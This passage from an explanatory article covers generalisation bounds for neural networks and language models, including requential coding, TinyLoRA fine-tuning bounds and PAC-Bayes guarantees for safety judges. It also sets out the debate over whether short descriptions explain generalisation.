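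All 30 networks have test errors below their bounds, but this is weak evidence, because a bound 36.65 points above the training error would exceed the test error of almost any network trained on true labels.

### Shorter descriptions of language models

Rounding weights to four bits leaves a file that grows in proportion to the size of the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, instead describe how to repeat the training. They train a "student" model on text that it generates itself, while a "teacher" model learns from real text:

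1. The student generates candidate batches of text with a pseudorandom generator whose seed is part of the agreed procedure.
2. An acceptance rule selects one batch in such a way that it is distributed like text from the teacher.
3. The file records only the number of the selected batch, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the file can regenerate the same batches and repeat the same training steps without the teacher. When the two models agree, any candidate works, so the step adds almost nothing to the file.

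For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, the file takes about one bit per weight. If we leave out a term for the variance of the loss, the bound adds about 0.9 bits per token to the training loss, compared with 2.9 bits at four bits per weight. Qiu and colleagues obtained a lower bound than an idealised four-bit version that loses no accuracy would give. The file also grew more slowly than the number of weights, so the guarantee improved with scale. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then rose as the model began to memorise.

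These bounds cover the student's smoothed log loss, not the teacher's. Qiu and colleagues also calculate the file's length rather than writing the file out, because the number of candidates needed to find the right batch grows exponentially with the divergence.

Another saving is possible because different files can describe models that behave identically. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) add up the prior weights of all versions of a model that have the same loss on every input. If two of three equally weighted versions behave alike, their shared weight is 2/3 instead of 1/3, which saves one bit. For small four-layer language models with rounded weights and activations, this lowered the bound on the log loss from about 0.63 to 0.60 bits per token in the best cases. The guarantee covers the rounded model that a developer would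 deploy.

### Small changes to large models

Fine-tuning needs a much shorter file, because the pretrained model can be part of the program that reads it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. These corrections are still too long for a useful bound, but TinyLoRA, a more compact variant, can train as little as one number.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. A language model's answers are random, so the paper expresses each choice of token as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and noise whose distribution does not depend on the model. The noise can then be treated as part of the data.

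They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it and rounded the student's correction to five possible values. Each of four areas (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries) had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee does not cover the ordinary fine-tuned model, and the student kept 84–97% of that model's accuracy.

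Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*) used similar corrections to adapt judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response is safe. Their shortest correction for the 32-layer judge Llama Guard 3 8B has one two-bit number per layer and a shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. They bound the classification error and the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the outcome. The table gives classification results for a smaller judge with one billion weights, on four collections of labelled responses.

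| Collection | Training examples | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.204 | 0.394 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.287 | 0.316 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.213 | 0.226 |

Ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous bound in every case, even on BeaverTails, because its corrections took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The compact judges' test errors on BeaverTails were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. Developers can deploy the compact judge as it is, and the guarantee covers it as long as the model it monitors and the prompts do not change.

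The bounds for fine-tuned models assume that the pretrained model does not depend on the training examples. The examples in both studies come from public collections, which the pretraining data may have included. If so, the prior depends on the training examples, and this would not be visible in the calculation.

### Comparison with a fresh test set

A test set usually gives a tighter guarantee with less work. With 50,000 test images that nobody used to choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor bounds the true risk to within 0.5 points of the test error. The bound for the compressed 12.5-kilobyte network, computed from 1.2 million training images, allows a gap of 17 points between training error and true risk. The test-set guarantee also applies to the original, uncompressed network.

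Holding out a test set can be less worthwhile when labelled examples are scarce, because its examples can't be used for training. Lamb and colleagues compared their bounds with those from held-out sets of different sizes. The held-out set gave better bounds once it took up about 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. Smaller held-out sets gave worse bounds, by up to 0.27 on Egida. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 0.03 of each other.

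A training-set bound also holds for every predictor in the class at once, so developers can try many versions and keep the one with the lowest bound. They only need to add log₂K bits to the file to record which of K settings they chose. But the version with the lowest bound may not have the lowest test error. When Lamb and colleagues chose judges by the bound, the average test error was 0.217, compared with 0.209 when they chose by error on a held-out 10% of the data.

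A test set also does not show why a model does well. Two corrections with the same held-out error get the same guarantee, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. The training-set bound depends on description length, so it might explain why a network generalises.

### Whether a short description explains generalisation

Wilson argues that these bounds already account for the behaviour that made deep learning seem mysterious. They depend on how strongly the prior favours the predictor that training returns, not on how many others are available, so a network with more weights than examples can generalise even though it can also fit random labels. He illustrates this with a degree-150 polynomial and a penalty that rises with the power of each term. It finds simple curves in structured data, yet can also fit pure noise. He concludes that understanding deep learning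 "does not require rethinking generalization", although he does not claim that deep learning is fully understood.

Much of this relies on the weighted union bound, which does not depend on the size of the class. The bound also differs between a network trained on true labels and the same architecture trained on random ones, whereas a bound computed from the class alone is the same for both.

It is less informative about networks that fit noisy labels. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and a network fits them all. Anyone with the inputs and the correct labels could work out from the network which labels were wrong, and recording that takes 0.47 bits per example on average. Even the sharper inequality then gives a bound of at least 0.28, however large the sample, while the network's true risk may be close to 0.10. Drawing the network at random from Q does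 not help if every draw fits all the labels. The bound is therefore consistent with benign overfitting, but it cannot show that the risk approaches the noise level, which the theorem of Koehler and colleagues does show for linear regression.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that when a network fits noisy labels, the gap between its training and test error is at least the noise level. They conclude that any bound on this gap is vacuous. That goes too far, since a guarantee of 28% error is much better than guessing.

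Their main objection is to the word "simplicity". Classical theory proves that a small class generalises, whereas newer explanations rely on the claim that training favours simple individual models, such as those with a small norm or a short description. They say they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

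The weighted union bound limits the gap of a single model by the length of its description, so it seems to be such a theorem. However, its proof uses only the fact that fewer than 2^(C+1) predictors have descriptions of at most C bits, and so form a small class. Sterkenburg and colleagues also observe that description length depends on the encoding, and that one can swap an encoding that gives a model a short description for one that gives it a long description.

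For example, the clinic could build the earlier reversal of answers for moles with odd diameters into its file format. Every file would stay the same length, and the bound would be equally valid. But on real photographs, short files can reach a low training error in the ordinary format and cannot in the altered one. The clinic can use the training error it measures to compute the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect this difference beforehand.

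The two sides are therefore right about different things. If a model already has a short file and a low training error, its guarantee doesn't require assuming that the world is simple. But predicting that training will succeed on a new problem requires assuming that the problem has a good solution that is short in the chosen format. Wilson's advice to combine a flexible class with a preference for compressible solutions relies on the same assumption.

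The computed bounds also explain less about large models than their values suggest. In the fine-tuning results, the billions of pretrained weights are part of the prior, so the bound accounts only for the few bits or kilobits learned in fine-tuning. For whole language models, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models take fewer bits to describe at the same loss. This fits Wilson's view that large networks tend toward compressible solutions, but it doesn't explain why training produces such models.
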